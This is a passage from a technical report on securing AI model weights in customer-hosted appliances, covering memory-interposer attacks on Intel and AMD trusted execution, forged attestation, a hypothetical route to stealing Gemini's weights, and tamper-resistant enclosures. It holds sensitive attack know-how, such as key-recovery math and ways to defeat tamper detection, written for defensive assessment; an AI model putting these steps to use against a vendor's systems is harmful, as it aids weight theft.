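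WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, reads memory traffic without altering it. The researchers recorded an Intel server's encrypted memory traffic and worked out the key that signs its SGX attestation reports, which let them forge reports. The equipment cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and the attack took about 45 minutes, according to Particle.news' *WireTap Attack Steals Intel SGX Attestation Keys via DDR4 Interposer*. According to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), both WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to its third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. For a few weeks, a vendor could have concluded that buying newer machines was enough protection.

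### TEE.fail

In late October 2025, the Georgia Tech and Purdue group disclosed an attack on servers with DDR5 memory. *TEE.fail*, a poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, reports that the equipment cost under $1,000 and that hobbyists could buy it second-hand. The poster cites an earlier estimate of around $170,000 from *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues. Their 2020 attack revealed which memory addresses a protected program was using but did not decrypt the data.

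The attack recovers a signing key from the pattern of repeated ciphertext. To sign an attestation report, the machine uses a permanent secret key *d* and a new secret number *k*. While it calculates with *k*, it fetches entries from a small table in memory. An entry has the same ciphertext each time, so the researchers could recognise which one the machine had fetched, and every fetch gave away a few bits of *k*. Anyone who knows *k* can compute the permanent key from the finished signature, which consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*:

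*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r*  (mod *n*)

Here *h* is a hash of the signed message and *n* is a fixed public number. The researchers needed to observe only one signature.

The researchers extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from a machine with a fifth-generation Xeon processor. Intel certifies this key, which in turn certifies the keys that sign individual reports. With it, the researchers could forge any SGX or TDX report, even for unprotected software running on any computer. Intel's attestation system gave the machine the status "UpToDate", meaning fully patched, so a verifier that rejects outdated machines would have accepted the forgeries.

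The researchers also got past NVIDIA's attestation without extracting a key from a GPU. They presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, which let them pass the checks for two applications while running both without a TEE. One of the applications was a front end for a language model. Both used dstack, software from Phala Network for running containers inside TDX.

Better protection for Intel's attestation key would not have stopped all of the researchers' attacks. They took a private key directly out of a protected program in a blockchain system called Secret and used it to obtain the network's master key. They also extracted signing keys from a standard encryption library inside a CVM on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature called Ciphertext Hiding to keep the host's software from reading encrypted memory, but it doesn't hide the traffic from a device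 on the memory bus.

The researchers did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that AMD's processors keep their attestation keys in a separate security processor on the chip, whereas Intel's SGX and TDX hold theirs in main memory, where an interposer can observe them in use.

The method requires control of the host's operating system as well as physical access. The equipment monitors only one memory channel, while a TDX server has at least sixteen. The method can't simply read the weights, because it works by matching ciphertext against a list of values that the attacker can guess. A 16-byte block of memory holds 16 one-byte weights, which can take 2¹²⁸ combinations, and each address would need its own list, so a thief would target the keys instead.

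It is unclear how long the attack takes. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a press report that calls it a "three-minute attack", but the researchers give no time in their poster. Three minutes can't include the work they had to do first, which was to learn how the processor arranges its memory and prepare the operating system. The price is a better guide to how much the risk has changed. On RAND's scale, $1,000 is the entire budget of the weakest class of attacker. The expertise required is still well beyond most attackers in that class, though a university laboratory or a specialist company could supply it.

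### Later work on attestation keys and GPUs

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the secret from which AMD's third-generation EPYC server processors, code-named Milan, derive their attestation key. The researchers worked entirely in software, running their own code on the security processor and then exploiting a flaw in the controller for the chip's fuses, which store permanent secrets. An attacker who has the extracted secret can make a vulnerable machine look updated. Milan is older than the AMD chips in current servers, but the result suggests that a vendor shouldn't treat AMD as a safe alternative to Intel merely because the interposer attacks yielded less on AMD.

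None of the interposer experiments read the memory of a GPU such as the H200, whose package has no slot for an interposer. According to Gu and colleagues, the threat model of NVIDIA's confidential computing excludes attacks that open the package and probe this memory. The memory's protection against such attacks is therefore the difficulty of carrying them out.

*CloakLM* (2026) assumes an attacker with physical access has got past that difficulty and can capture the raw contents of GPU memory or the traffic on the PCIe link. The weights are an "unusually stable target" because they stay in large continuous regions while the model runs, and the GPU reads them in a predictable order. The attacker would still lack the software's record of which bytes belong to which part of the model, and *CloakLM* tries to make that record harder to reconstruct by disguising the layout. This might slow a thief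 down, but it is much weaker protection than encryption.

Another possible route is power analysis, which infers secrets from changes in a chip's electricity consumption. Researchers have used it for years to extract encryption keys, and one group has reported that small GPUs in edge devices leak weights through physical signals. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that extracting weights this way is "harder than you think". To copy a large model, an attacker would have to recover hundreds of billions of weights, compared with a few hundred bits for an encryption key.

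### A substitute model from ciphertext patterns

An attacker might also use the repeated ciphertext to build a substitute for the model without recovering its weights. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied this for models that run inside a TEE on an ordinary processor. The program loads the weights before it starts calculating, so the changing ciphertext comes from its intermediate results and reveals the weights only partially and indirectly. The researchers thought exact recovery was hopeless because earlier studies had found that one to five wrong values among ten million can make a model useless.

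However, very different weights can do the same job. Yuan and colleagues trained 40,000 tiny networks on a simple logical task and plotted their weights. The successful networks were scattered widely, with many failures in between. An attacker therefore doesn't need the victim's particular weights if another set works as well.

The method trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to turn a record of where the ciphertext repeated while a model was running into weights for a substitute model. The attacker trains the hypernetwork in advance on their own models, using data of the same general type as the victim's, such as natural images or chest X-rays, and then feeds it a record from the victim model. One run of the victim model is enough if it gives a yes-or-no answer or predicts a number. If it sorts inputs into *k* classes, the attacker needs at least *k* runs and builds *k* substitutes,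 each of which recognises one class.

The researchers generated more than 8,000 sets of weights this way, with test accuracy between 77 and 97 percent. They didn't have to query the victim model or know its structure. They assumed that the attacker already had the ciphertext records, because they were studying how to analyze the records, not how to collect them.

HyperTheft shows that encrypted memory can leak a model's function even if nobody extracts a key. But its method is far from being able to copy Gemini. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so the same approach would need 100,000 substitutes to imitate a single choice, which the researchers did not attempt. A large model's intermediate results also stay mostly in the GPUs, where an interposer on the server's main memory can't record them. The method is a more realistic threat to a small classifier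 that runs on a CPU, such as one for medical images.

### What the chipmakers exclude

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results, but they say their products don't promise protection against this kind of physical attack. In its notice on TEE.fail, Intel says the research "does not change" its earlier statement to that effect. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for the same reason, and it responded the same way to Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. NVIDIA's architecture for closed models on customers' premises has the same exclusion and relies on Intel or AMD processors for half of its protection.

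These exclusions are reasonable for a cloud data centre. The cloud company guards the building and would lose its business if customers caught it soldering probes to their servers. TEEs still protect those customers from a hacked host or a dishonest administrator working remotely. Chuang and colleagues advise users to make sure they trust their cloud provider.

With a sealed appliance, the customer guards the building, but the vendor's weights are at risk. The physical attacks that chipmakers exclude from their threat models are therefore the vendor's main concern. NVIDIA markets its architecture for this setting but still excludes these attacks, so a model provider that adopts the design needs another source of physical protection.

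### From a forged report to Gemini's weights

Google's connected server uses fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors, the same generation from which Chuang and colleagues extracted the attestation key. Replacing them with the next generation, Xeon 6, wouldn't solve the problem, since Intel's notice lists it too.

A customer with a forged report would still need to complete several more steps to get readable weights. The following assessment of those steps is an inference from published documents. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such an attack on Google's server, and no theft of model weights by this method is publicly known.

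**Control of the host software.** TEE.fail needs a modified operating system, and Google installs and manages the software on this server. A customer would have to replace that software or break into it, and Google might notice. But the attestation key belongs to the processor, and the customer has the machine before Google's technician arrives, so they could extract the key then using their own software. Google could address that risk by resetting the processor's credentials during installation, with an Intel function Sakurai mentions called SGX Factory Reset. The reset wouldn't protect the new credentials when the customer later opens the machine for maintenance. Google would see the server go offline, but that also happens during an ordinary repair.

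**Google's register of machines.** If Google records each processor's identity along with the server's service tag, it can reject a report signed with a key from another computer. Its documentation doesn't specify whether it does. This check would stop a thief who extracted a key from a second-hand Xeon server, but not a customer who extracted the key from the registered machine, because the forged report would carry the right identity.

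Chuang and colleagues had to use a GPU report from another computer, but this customer already has eight genuine H200s. If Google checked the reports from those GPUs, it would find them correct, including that the GPUs are in confidential mode. But the reports can't show that the program requesting the key will send the weights only to those GPUs.

**Delivery of the key.** If the verifier accepts the forged evidence, the key service encrypts the weights' key for whichever program the evidence describes. In a standard design, that program could be the customer's own, running in ordinary memory. The customer could then decrypt the file of weights, which is probably already on the server's drives. Google may have other, unpublished defences, such as limiting how often a machine receives the key or investigating unexplained restarts.

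Gaining control of the host software looks like the hardest of these steps for the customer. The register and the GPU check add little protection once the customer has a key from the appliance itself. An air-gapped appliance would be less secure if it relied on the same Intel attestation, because no one at Google would see a suspicious restart or a repeated request for the key.

Not everyone with $1,000 could extract Gemini's weights. The customer would have to repeat difficult research on a system that Google designed to resist such attacks, and would risk losing a contract and a machine worth far more than $1,000. But the vendor would then be relying largely on the customer's lack of skill or unwillingness to try.

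### Lists of processors and proofs of location

Most of the fixes proposed since TEE.fail try to verify which machine is requesting a secret, or who is in charge of that machine. How much they help depends on where a forger got the attestation key.

| Remedy | Key from some other computer | Key from the appliance itself |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved processors | Blocks the forged report | No effect, because the appliance is on the list |
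| Certificate of ownership or location | Blocks the forged report, if the verifier insists on a trusted owner | No effect while the certificate is valid |
| Binding of CPU and GPU evidence | Little effect, because a forger controls the CPU's evidence | Little effect, for the same reason |
| Memory encryption that doesn't repeat | Would prevent the known extraction | Would prevent the known extraction |

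Chuang and colleagues recommend the first two. A list of approved processors is the simplest, since each processor has a unique identifier that the verifier can read from the attestation report or the manufacturer's certificates. Sakurai's version adds a certificate in which an organisation vouches that it manages the processor with that identifier. Checking the certificate took about 5 milliseconds on a TDX machine. A forger can't use a stolen key with another machine's certificate, because the manufacturer has tied the key to the processor it came from.

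Intel has a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes an endorsement as a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The signer is the owner, a cloud provider or a company that manages the machines, not Intel. Intel's software makes an endorsement valid for five years by default, although the draft recommends shorter periods because the format has no built-in way to withdraw one. AMD offers cloud providers something comparable, a signing key that identifies the provider.

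Other schemes rely on evidence of the machine's location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes that a cloud provider vouch for a TPM, a separate security chip in the server, and that the server link the TPM's evidence to the TEE's report. Sakurai describes a registry, run by an alliance with a similar name, in which independent organisations record where each processor is. Members may have to visit a machine to register it, and a majority must approve the entry.

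All these schemes assume that the organisation in charge of a machine will keep attackers away from it. Sakurai states this assumption explicitly, excluding attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. With a sealed appliance, that organisation is the customer. A bank could truthfully sign an endorsement stating that it owns the server and keeps it in a locked room in its headquarters. Google would then know where the server was and who could open it, but the bank could still attach an interposer the next day. A certificate signed by Google would not prevent this either, since it would prove only that Google had supplied or approved the machine.

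Proofs of location still help against people other than the machine's host. They stop an outsider from using a key extracted elsewhere to impersonate an appliance, and they let the vendor remove a machine from its approved list if it suspects theft. They also help when a third party hosts the machine. If Cirrascale keeps a customer's Gemini appliance in its own data centre, Google can use a proof of location to confirm that the customer can't reach it. Google then has to trust Cirrascale, which would put its business at risk by stealing the model and has much less reason to do so.

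### Binding the CPU to the GPU

The borrowed GPU report worked because nothing tied it to the computer that presented it. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) sets out a common format for reporting on the GPU and the computer together. Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA wrote the draft, which was submitted to the IETF in May 2026. Under this format, the verifier states whether all the components are "provably bound to each other", and the relying party should release its secrets only if they are.

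This should make it harder to attach a distant GPU's report to a genuine TDX machine, but it probably wouldn't help much against an extracted Intel key. The link between the two reports depends on the software in the CVM, and someone who can forge the CVM's report can make it describe software that checked the GPU correctly. A customer who owns both the processor and the GPUs also doesn't need a distant GPU's report.

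The draft is also a poor fit for an appliance with a large model. It was written for Microsoft's Azure cloud and assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over links such as NVLink. A model spread across several H200s has to share intermediate results over such links. A vendor could adapt the format, but would have to decide what the verifier should require of the links between the GPUs.

### New memory encryption

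Of these remedies, only memory encryption whose output changes with every write, even if the data and address stay the same, would address the cause. Intel's original SGX for PCs worked this way and, as Sakurai notes, resisted this class of attack, but Intel has discontinued it, partly because it reduced speed.

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't change the encryption engine in current processors by issuing new microcode, the low-level instructions that chipmakers can replace after sale. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Even a chipmaker that started now would need years to design and produce one, and appliances already in customers' buildings would keep their old processors.

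In the meantime, vendors can reduce the exposure by doing less with secret keys in main memory. For example, an external hardware security module can hold the long-term keys. But the CVM must still prove its identity to receive the key to the weights, and current Intel processors handle both steps through memory that an interposer can monitor. A vendor that can't trust the customer therefore needs a tamper-resistant enclosure to block physical access to the memory slots.

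## Tamper-resistant enclosures

To protect a sealed appliance from a memory interposer, an enclosure has to keep people, including the machine's owner, away from the memory slots. Sellers call many products tamper-resistant, from a sticker on a lid to a box that destroys its own secrets, but most of these products couldn't do this.

### Four protections under one name

Locks and seals are the simplest protections. A lock makes a case slower to open, and a seal provides tamper evidence: if it is broken, someone has opened the case. A seal can reveal tampering by a technician who had ten minutes alone with the rack, but only if someone inspects it. If the customer is the thief, only the vendor has a reason to inspect the seal, and the vendor might visit just once a year.

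A switch under the lid can log when someone opens the case, but it can't stop them. Many ordinary servers have one, including Dell's PowerEdge line, which Google's certified machine belongs to. Whoever administers the server may be able to clear the log.

An enclosure with tamper response erases the secret keys when its sensors detect a breach. It has to keep working when the machine is unplugged, so it usually needs a battery.

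The last kind is software that does not start, or a key service that does not release the key, after a failed check. The check can catch an altered program, but it doesn't monitor the case, so it can miss a device that silently records signals on a wire.

| Protection | Administrator with only software access | Employee with a few minutes | Owner with a laboratory | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock or seal | No effect | Slows the attack and may expose it | No effect unless the vendor inspects the machine | Little effect |
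| Switch and log | No effect | May expose the attack | Little effect, because the owner controls the log | Little effect |
| Enclosure that erases keys | No effect on software attacks | Stops the attack | May stop it, if the sensors cover every way in | Raises the cost |
| Refusal after a failed check | Stops altered software | Stops altered software | Fails if the owner can forge an attestation | Fails in the same way |

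A vendor worried about a customer with a laboratory therefore needs an enclosure that erases keys. It also needs the software checks, because an enclosure does not stop an administrator from attacking over the network.

### What FIPS 140-3 requires

The usual yardstick for such enclosures is FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that hold keys and encrypt data. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), from the US standards agency, defines four levels and takes the detailed requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. Independent laboratories test the products. For hardware, the physical requirements are roughly these:

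- Level 1 requires production-grade components and no special protection against someone who opens the box.
- Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as an opaque case with seals or locks.
- Level 3 adds a strong enclosure that erases the keys when someone opens a cover or door. Any vents have to keep out probes.
- Level 4 requires sensors around the whole module, so that cutting or drilling from any side erases the keys. The module also has to protect itself against abnormal temperatures and voltages.

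*FIPS 140-3*, a summary by the consultancy Corsec, likewise puts tamper evidence at level 2 and tamper detection and response at level 3. The temperature requirement matters because memory chips keep their contents longer when cold, so a thief might chill a module to preserve the keys after the power goes off. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the newest edition of the international standard, calls this requirement "environmental failure protection".

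The difference between levels 3 and 4 is large in practice. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) compares two products certified under the previous version, FIPS 140-2. Amazon's module for its cloud key service, at level 3, has a hard metal case with a removable cover and an internal switch. IBM's 4767, at level 4, has a sensor envelope around its circuits and voltage and temperature sensors. Someone who drilled through a case wall without moving the cover might not trigger a switch, but in IBM's module they would have to get past the envelope.

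A buyer should check the date and scope of a certificate. Under NIST's schedule, FIPS 140-2 certificates were valid for new systems only until 21 September 2026. A certificate covers only the module the laboratory tested. Google Cloud specifies FIPS-certified drives for its connected server, for example, but the drives' certification does not cover the case around them. NIST warns that meeting the standard is not enough to make a module secure.

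### How a security module erases its keys

The circuit board in a level 4 hardware security module is typically wrapped in a mesh of fine conductive tracks and embedded in resin. A small circuit continually measures the mesh's electrical properties. Cutting a track or connecting two of them changes the measurement and sets off an alarm.

The module keeps its master key in a small battery-powered memory. When the alarm goes off, the circuit overwrites this memory or cuts its power. Erasing a 32-byte key takes a tiny fraction of a second. The module doesn't need to erase data it has encrypted under the master key. In the envelope encryption described earlier, erasing the only copy of *K*₂ makes the encrypted data key *D* and the encrypted weights *C* useless.

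An honest customer can lose the keys just by missing a maintenance date and letting the battery run out. Without power, the module can't detect whether someone has opened it, so it has to treat the loss of power as a breach.

### The IBM 4758

IBM's 4758 security module shows that a tamper-resistant enclosure can work well, but also that a thief can still get the keys. It went on sale in 1998 with a tamper-responding enclosure and a level 4 certificate under FIPS 140-1, the first version of the standard, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. Banks used it to protect the keys behind cash machines and PINs. Staat and colleagues cite an analysis by the security researcher Ross Anderson, who found that the 4758 protected well against physical attacks. They knew of no public report of a successful real-world attack on a state-of-the-art security module.

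In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys from a 4758 without opening it. They used commands allowed by IBM's banking software, the Common Cryptographic Architecture. The module was supposed to let outside programs use its keys but never read them.

Part of the attack exploited the fact that the module would create many keys and encrypt the same test message with each one. The module used DES, an old cipher with 2⁵⁶ possible keys. Searching for one particular key takes up to 2⁵⁶ guesses. But if an attacker has the same message encrypted under 2¹⁴ different keys (about 16,000), each guess can be compared with all the results at once, and the expected number of guesses before one matches falls to about

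2⁵⁶ / 2¹⁴ = 2⁴²

which is 16,000 times fewer. Having found one key, the researchers used a weakness in how the software joined the halves of longer keys to make the module export its stronger keys, encrypted under a key they knew.

The attackers needed about 20 minutes with the module, an insider's permission to combine key parts, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing. The enclosure worked as designed, since nobody breached it. IBM later corrected the software.

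A sealed appliance that keeps the key to its weights in an excellent security module has the same weakness, because the module eventually has to send the key to the server that runs the model. A customer with a forged attestation could request the key through the normal command without triggering the module to erase anything. The vendor therefore has to protect the server as well as the module, which is much harder.

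### From a card to an eight-GPU server

Heat is the first obstacle. IBM's 4767 is a PCIe card, and a PCIe slot supplies at most 75 watts. The eight H200 GPUs in Google's connected server can alone use up to 5,600 watts (700 watts each), about 75 times as much.

A small module can pass its heat through a solid case. A server like Google's needs a strong flow of air, which engineers can estimate from the power *P*, the density of air *ρ*, its heat capacity *c* and the rise in its temperature *ΔT*:

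flow = *P* / (*ρ* × *c* × *ΔT*)

For 5,600 watts and a rise of 15°C, this gives about 300 litres of air per second, compared with 4 litres for a 75-watt card. An enclosure for the server therefore needs large openings, and a probe could enter through them. Designers could put metal foam or a bent air channel behind the openings to block a straight path. They could also cool the chips with liquid in a closed loop and pass the heat through the enclosure's wall, but this means redesigning the server.

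Power and network cables have to pass through the wall too. The vendor can encrypt the network traffic, but the sensors still have to cover the edges of every hole. But an enclosure around the whole server would also protect the links inside it. This would help a vendor using H200s a good deal, because these Hopper GPUs exchange data over NVLink without encryption in NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode.

Repairs are harder to reconcile with a sealed box. If each GPU has a 5 percent chance of failing in a year, a server with eight has a 34 percent chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.95⁸). Fans, drives and memory modules also fail. The vendor can replace the whole server, install spare GPUs in advance, or send a technician to open the enclosure and then load new keys. All three cost more than letting the customer change a part. Google makes customers responsible for maintaining its connected server,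 which would be impractical if opening the lid erased the keys.

The server also has far more to erase: its eight GPUs can hold 1,128 gigabytes of readable data, while a security module may have to erase only 32 bytes. An H200 can move about 4.8 terabytes per second to and from its memory, so it could in principle overwrite all 141 gigabytes in about 0.03 seconds, but only if it still has power and executes the command. If the enclosure cuts the power instead, the memory loses its contents, though not instantly. The enclosure would need to detect an intruder early enough that the weights are gone before anyone can reach the chips.

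### Detecting intruders by radio

Staat and colleagues wanted to protect a whole server without wrapping it in a mesh. Their design, presented at the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, has two antennas inside the metal case. One sends radio waves, which bounce off the walls and components, and the other measures what arrives. Moving a cable or inserting a needle changes the reflections.

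The main version of the system measured the signal at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz. At each frequency, it compared the current strength *h* with the strength *h*₀ from a reference measurement that the researchers had made when they knew the server was untouched:

*d* = 1 − 2*hh*₀ / (*h*² + *h*₀²) = (*h* − *h*₀)² / (*h*² + *h*₀²)

The result is 0 if the strengths are equal and approaches 1 if they are very different. The system averages *d* over the frequencies and raises the alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

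The researchers tested this on a running Dell PowerEdge 2850, a much older and smaller server than Google's. A robot inserted a needle one millimetre thick 40 millimetres deep through holes in the lid. The test lasted ten days, and the processor alternated between idling and full load to vary the temperature. Before the test, the system took 300 measurements of the untouched server and discarded the 30 percent of frequencies that varied most. It then detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, depending on the time. A version with radio chips that cost less than $5 detected it at 90 to 108 positions.

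Opening the lid disturbs the signal more than a needle does, so a system like this should easily detect someone installing an interposer in the usual way. Tampering is harder to detect where the radio waves barely reach. The robot could have tested 170 positions, but the researchers left out 53, nearly all of them in a part of the server that the antennas covered poorly. They also warned that the underside of the main circuit board would probably be open to attack. More antennas might improve the coverage, but the researchers thought protecting the underside would require a redesign.

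The reported rate of zero false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers set the threshold after the test, at a level where no measurement of the untouched server would have raised an alarm. The test also lasted only ten days, and a system that averaged one false alarm a week would have about a 24 percent chance of getting through ten days without one. That rate might be acceptable if an alarm only notified a guard, but a hospital could not use an appliance that erased its keys every week.

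A follow-up study, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025), used a desktop computer and a band only 20 megahertz wide, since a transmitter that occupies 7 gigahertz may break radio regulations. With the computer's fan off, the system missed 24 percent of the needles and gave no false alarms. With the fan on, 83 percent of the measurements of the untouched computer raised an alarm. Raising the alarm threshold stopped the false alarms, but the system then missed 77 percent of the needles.

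To fix this, they added a programmable reflector, a circuit board with 64 small elements that can each reflect radio waves in two ways. They searched for a setting that made the signal least sensitive to the fan. With the old threshold, false alarms fell from 83 to 2.4 percent, but missed needles rose from 7 to 20 percent, because the system had previously raised an alarm at almost everything. With a new threshold, there were no false alarms, but the system missed 23 percent of the needles. The reflector nearly cancelled the effect of the fan, but the system, limited to a narrow band, still missed about one needle in five. Even a false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent would be too high for an appliance that checked itself every few seconds, because it would erase its keys within minutes.

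Shaygan Tabar and colleagues also considered an attacker who has an exact copy of the machine, such as a customer who has bought two appliances. This attacker can measure on the copy how a needle changes the signal, then transmit a second signal that cancels the change on the real machine. The reflector makes this harder if its setting is secret and random. With such a setting, the attack went unnoticed less than 10 percent of the time at the best frequencies, in calculations based on their measurements. The original study had assumed that no attacker could predict the effect of an intrusion.

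Neither study tested a server with eight GPUs, whose fans and temperature swings are much larger. Both kept the measuring equipment outside the case. A real appliance would need it inside, with a battery, because otherwise a customer could unplug the server, open it and plug it in again.

### Enclosures for AI chips

A smaller enclosure, around one accelerator, avoids some of these problems because the server's fans, drives and power supplies stay outside, where the customer can repair them. Data that leaves the enclosure has to be encrypted. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a secure enclosure and a processor that monitors how the chip is used. The proposal is meant to let governments and companies verify claims about AI development, but the physical problem is the same, since the chip's owner may be the adversary.

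*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes several ways a device could respond to a breach. It could delete a key that the GPU needs to start, blow fuses inside the chip, or delete the calibration values that the chip's connections depend on. Deleting a key protects the weights on the drive. Disabling the chip also stops the customer from using it again, which matters more for enforcing rules about AI development than for protecting a model.

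The same work discusses enclosures that need no battery. Their covers contain a physical unclonable function, a structure with tiny random variations that nobody can reproduce. The device measures these variations and calculates a key from them. Drilling through the cover changes the measurements, so the device can no longer calculate the key. This suits an appliance in storage or in transit. But while the model is running, the readable weights are in the GPU's memory, so the appliance still needs sensors that react immediately.

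Thiergart and colleagues would require tamper protection for AI accelerators wherever confidential data is in readable form, including the compute cores. Their draft standard doesn't specify a mechanism, and says only that the response to tampering "may include" erasing sensitive data. They also advise AI companies to approach chipmakers while a chip is still being designed, because such features take years to develop. A vendor shipping an appliance in 2026 can't add them to an existing chip such as the H200.

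### Cirrascale's self-disabling appliance

Cirrascale's publicity suggests that its Gemini appliance already has something like this. Driggers, the chief executive, told VentureBeat that if a customer does "anything that is against confidential compute", the machine turns off and the model is gone. He said the machine also stores a marker recording the violation and "has to come back to us, or back to Dell or back to Google". Network World reported a broader claim from the company, that the machine shuts down after "any intrusion to the machine".

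Driggers's wording fits software that refuses to run after a failed check better than an enclosure that senses a breach. For example, attestation would fail if a customer started an altered image or took a GPU out of confidential mode. "Any intrusion" could equally mean an opened lid or a hacker. The marker would be tamper evidence, like the log of a case switch.

The published technical material supports only part of the claim. Google's documentation for the connected server, which may or may not be the same machine, describes a temporary shutdown when the link to Google fails. The model can run again once the link returns. The documentation mentions no tamper sensor, permanent marker or forced return. Dell's description of Gemini's protection refers to confidential computing on the CPU and GPU with remote attestation, but mentions no special enclosure.

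Google could produce much of what Driggers describes without a sensor, by putting a machine's identity on a blocked list after a suspicious report. The machine would then stay unusable until someone at Google cleared it. To the customer, this would look like a marker that forced a return. An air-gapped appliance would have to store the marker itself, in a place the customer can't erase or restore from an earlier copy.

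A software check alone might never detect a memory interposer that only reads traffic, because the software and settings would stay the same. Turning off the power would also not stop the customer from opening the case and restarting the machine. A vendor could test this by disconnecting an appliance, removing and replacing the lid, and checking whether it still starts. If it does, the enclosure has no effective tamper response.

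The forced return also depends on the customer's cooperation. Driggers said either Cirrascale or the customer owns the hardware. A customer trying to steal the model could keep the machine and breach the contract, or copy what it wanted before sending the machine back.

### Removable key modules

Some cloud companies put a key in a part of their on-site equipment that the customer can remove. AWS Outposts, Amazon's hardware for customers' premises, encrypts stored data under a key that depends on a removable device called the Nitro Security Key. If the customer destroys the device before returning the equipment, neither Amazon nor a thief who gets the drives can read the data.

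Google has a similar step for its small, portable air-gapped appliance, which is a different machine from the eight-GPU Gemini server. Google Cloud's *Return the device* tells customers to remove and destroy the YubiKeys, small hardware devices that store keys, before sending the appliance back. Google Cloud also wipes returned appliances and lets customers keep their encryption keys in their own hardware security module.

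These modules protect the customer's data from whoever receives the machine next. A vendor could protect its weights the same way by shipping an appliance with encrypted drives and sending the key module separately. A thief who stole the appliance in transit would then have no key. At the end of the contract, the vendor could take the module back or watch the customer destroy it, so the old drives no longer posed a risk.

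This would not help against a customer who attacked the appliance while the module was in place. The module has to make the weights usable whenever the model starts, and an interposer or a forged attestation could expose the key at that moment. A customer who had copied the key could hand over the module on the last day and still decrypt their own copy of the weights.

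## Administration kept by the vendor

A vendor whose appliance has no tamper-responding enclosure can still control what software the machine runs, whether it can start and who repairs it. Google keeps many of these controls on its connected Gemini server. At an air-gapped site, Google may keep very few, because it can't reach the machine remotely and may have no staff there.

### Who holds each control

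The host operating system manages the physical machine and starts the confidential virtual machines (CVMs). Firmware, the low-level software in the machine's chips, runs before the operating system. The remote management controller (iDRAC on Google's certified Dell server) is a small separate computer on the main board. An administrator can use it to turn the server on, change its settings or install another operating system, even when the main processors are off.

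In the table, "unstated" means that the companies' public documents don't assign the control to anyone.

| Control | Connected server | Air-gapped racks | Cirrascale appliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host operating system | Google | Infrastructure operator: Google, a partner or the customer | Cirrascale installs it; later control unstated |
| Firmware | Unstated; the customer maintains the hardware | Google oversees patches; the operator applies them | Unstated |
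| Remote management controller | Customer before installation; unstated afterwards | Probably the operator | Unstated |
| Attestation service | Google, with certificates from Intel | Unstated | Unstated |
| Updates | Google | Google prepares them; the operator brings them in | Private connection to Google, or a replacement server |
| Logs | Google monitors its own software | Operator | Unstated |
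| Repair and return | Customer, with Dell | Probably the operator and the hardware maker | Cirrascale, Dell or Google takes the machine back after a violation |

The most worrying gap in the connected column concerns the remote management controller. The customer needs the controller's password to test the server before Google arrives, and Google Cloud doesn't say whether the technician changes that password. The controller and the server's main network adapters have to reach each other during installation, but the customer can block that traffic afterwards, so Google probably doesn't rely on this route for daily administration.

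A customer who kept administrative control of the server could replace Google's host system. This would not decrypt the confidential VM's memory, and Google would lose contact with the server. But it would give the customer control of the host, which is one of the things an attacker needs for TEE.fail, the physical attack on Intel's attestation keys.

Cirrascale has published the least about administration. Cirrascale (2026) lists hardware configurations, performance tuning and dedicated support as the company's contribution, and refers mostly to machines in the company's own data centres. Cirrascale's chief executive, Driggers, told VentureBeat that customers' administrators can prioritise users, allocate tokens and adjust how much text the model accepts. Those settings control how the model is used and don't require access to the host.

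### What the platform operator can and can't do

A table in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what each party controls, what the others rely on it for and what they must keep from it. The platform operator runs the physical host, rolls out firmware, starts the CVMs and manages the network and storage. The others rely on it for "availability, correct launch mechanics, and approved platform operation". They don't trust it with readable weights, the keys to them or the decrypted memory of a running model.

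The operator can turn the machine off, block its network connection or refuse to start the model, and NVIDIA says confidential computing doesn't prevent any of this. These actions cut off the customer's service without exposing the weights. Attestation reduces the vendor's need to trust the operator to launch the model correctly, because the wrong image shouldn't receive the key unless the operator can forge the evidence.

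On the connected server, Google and the customer share the operator's role. The customer provides the hardware, power and network, and Google runs the host software. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* similarly assigns firmware and host software jointly to the platform operator and the company that builds or assembles the server.

NVIDIA's table also assigns key release and host administration to different parties, at least by default. Google appears to do both on the connected server. This doesn't put the weights at risk, because they belong to Google, but it gives the customer fewer independent checks on who can reach its data.

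### In the customer's hands before installation

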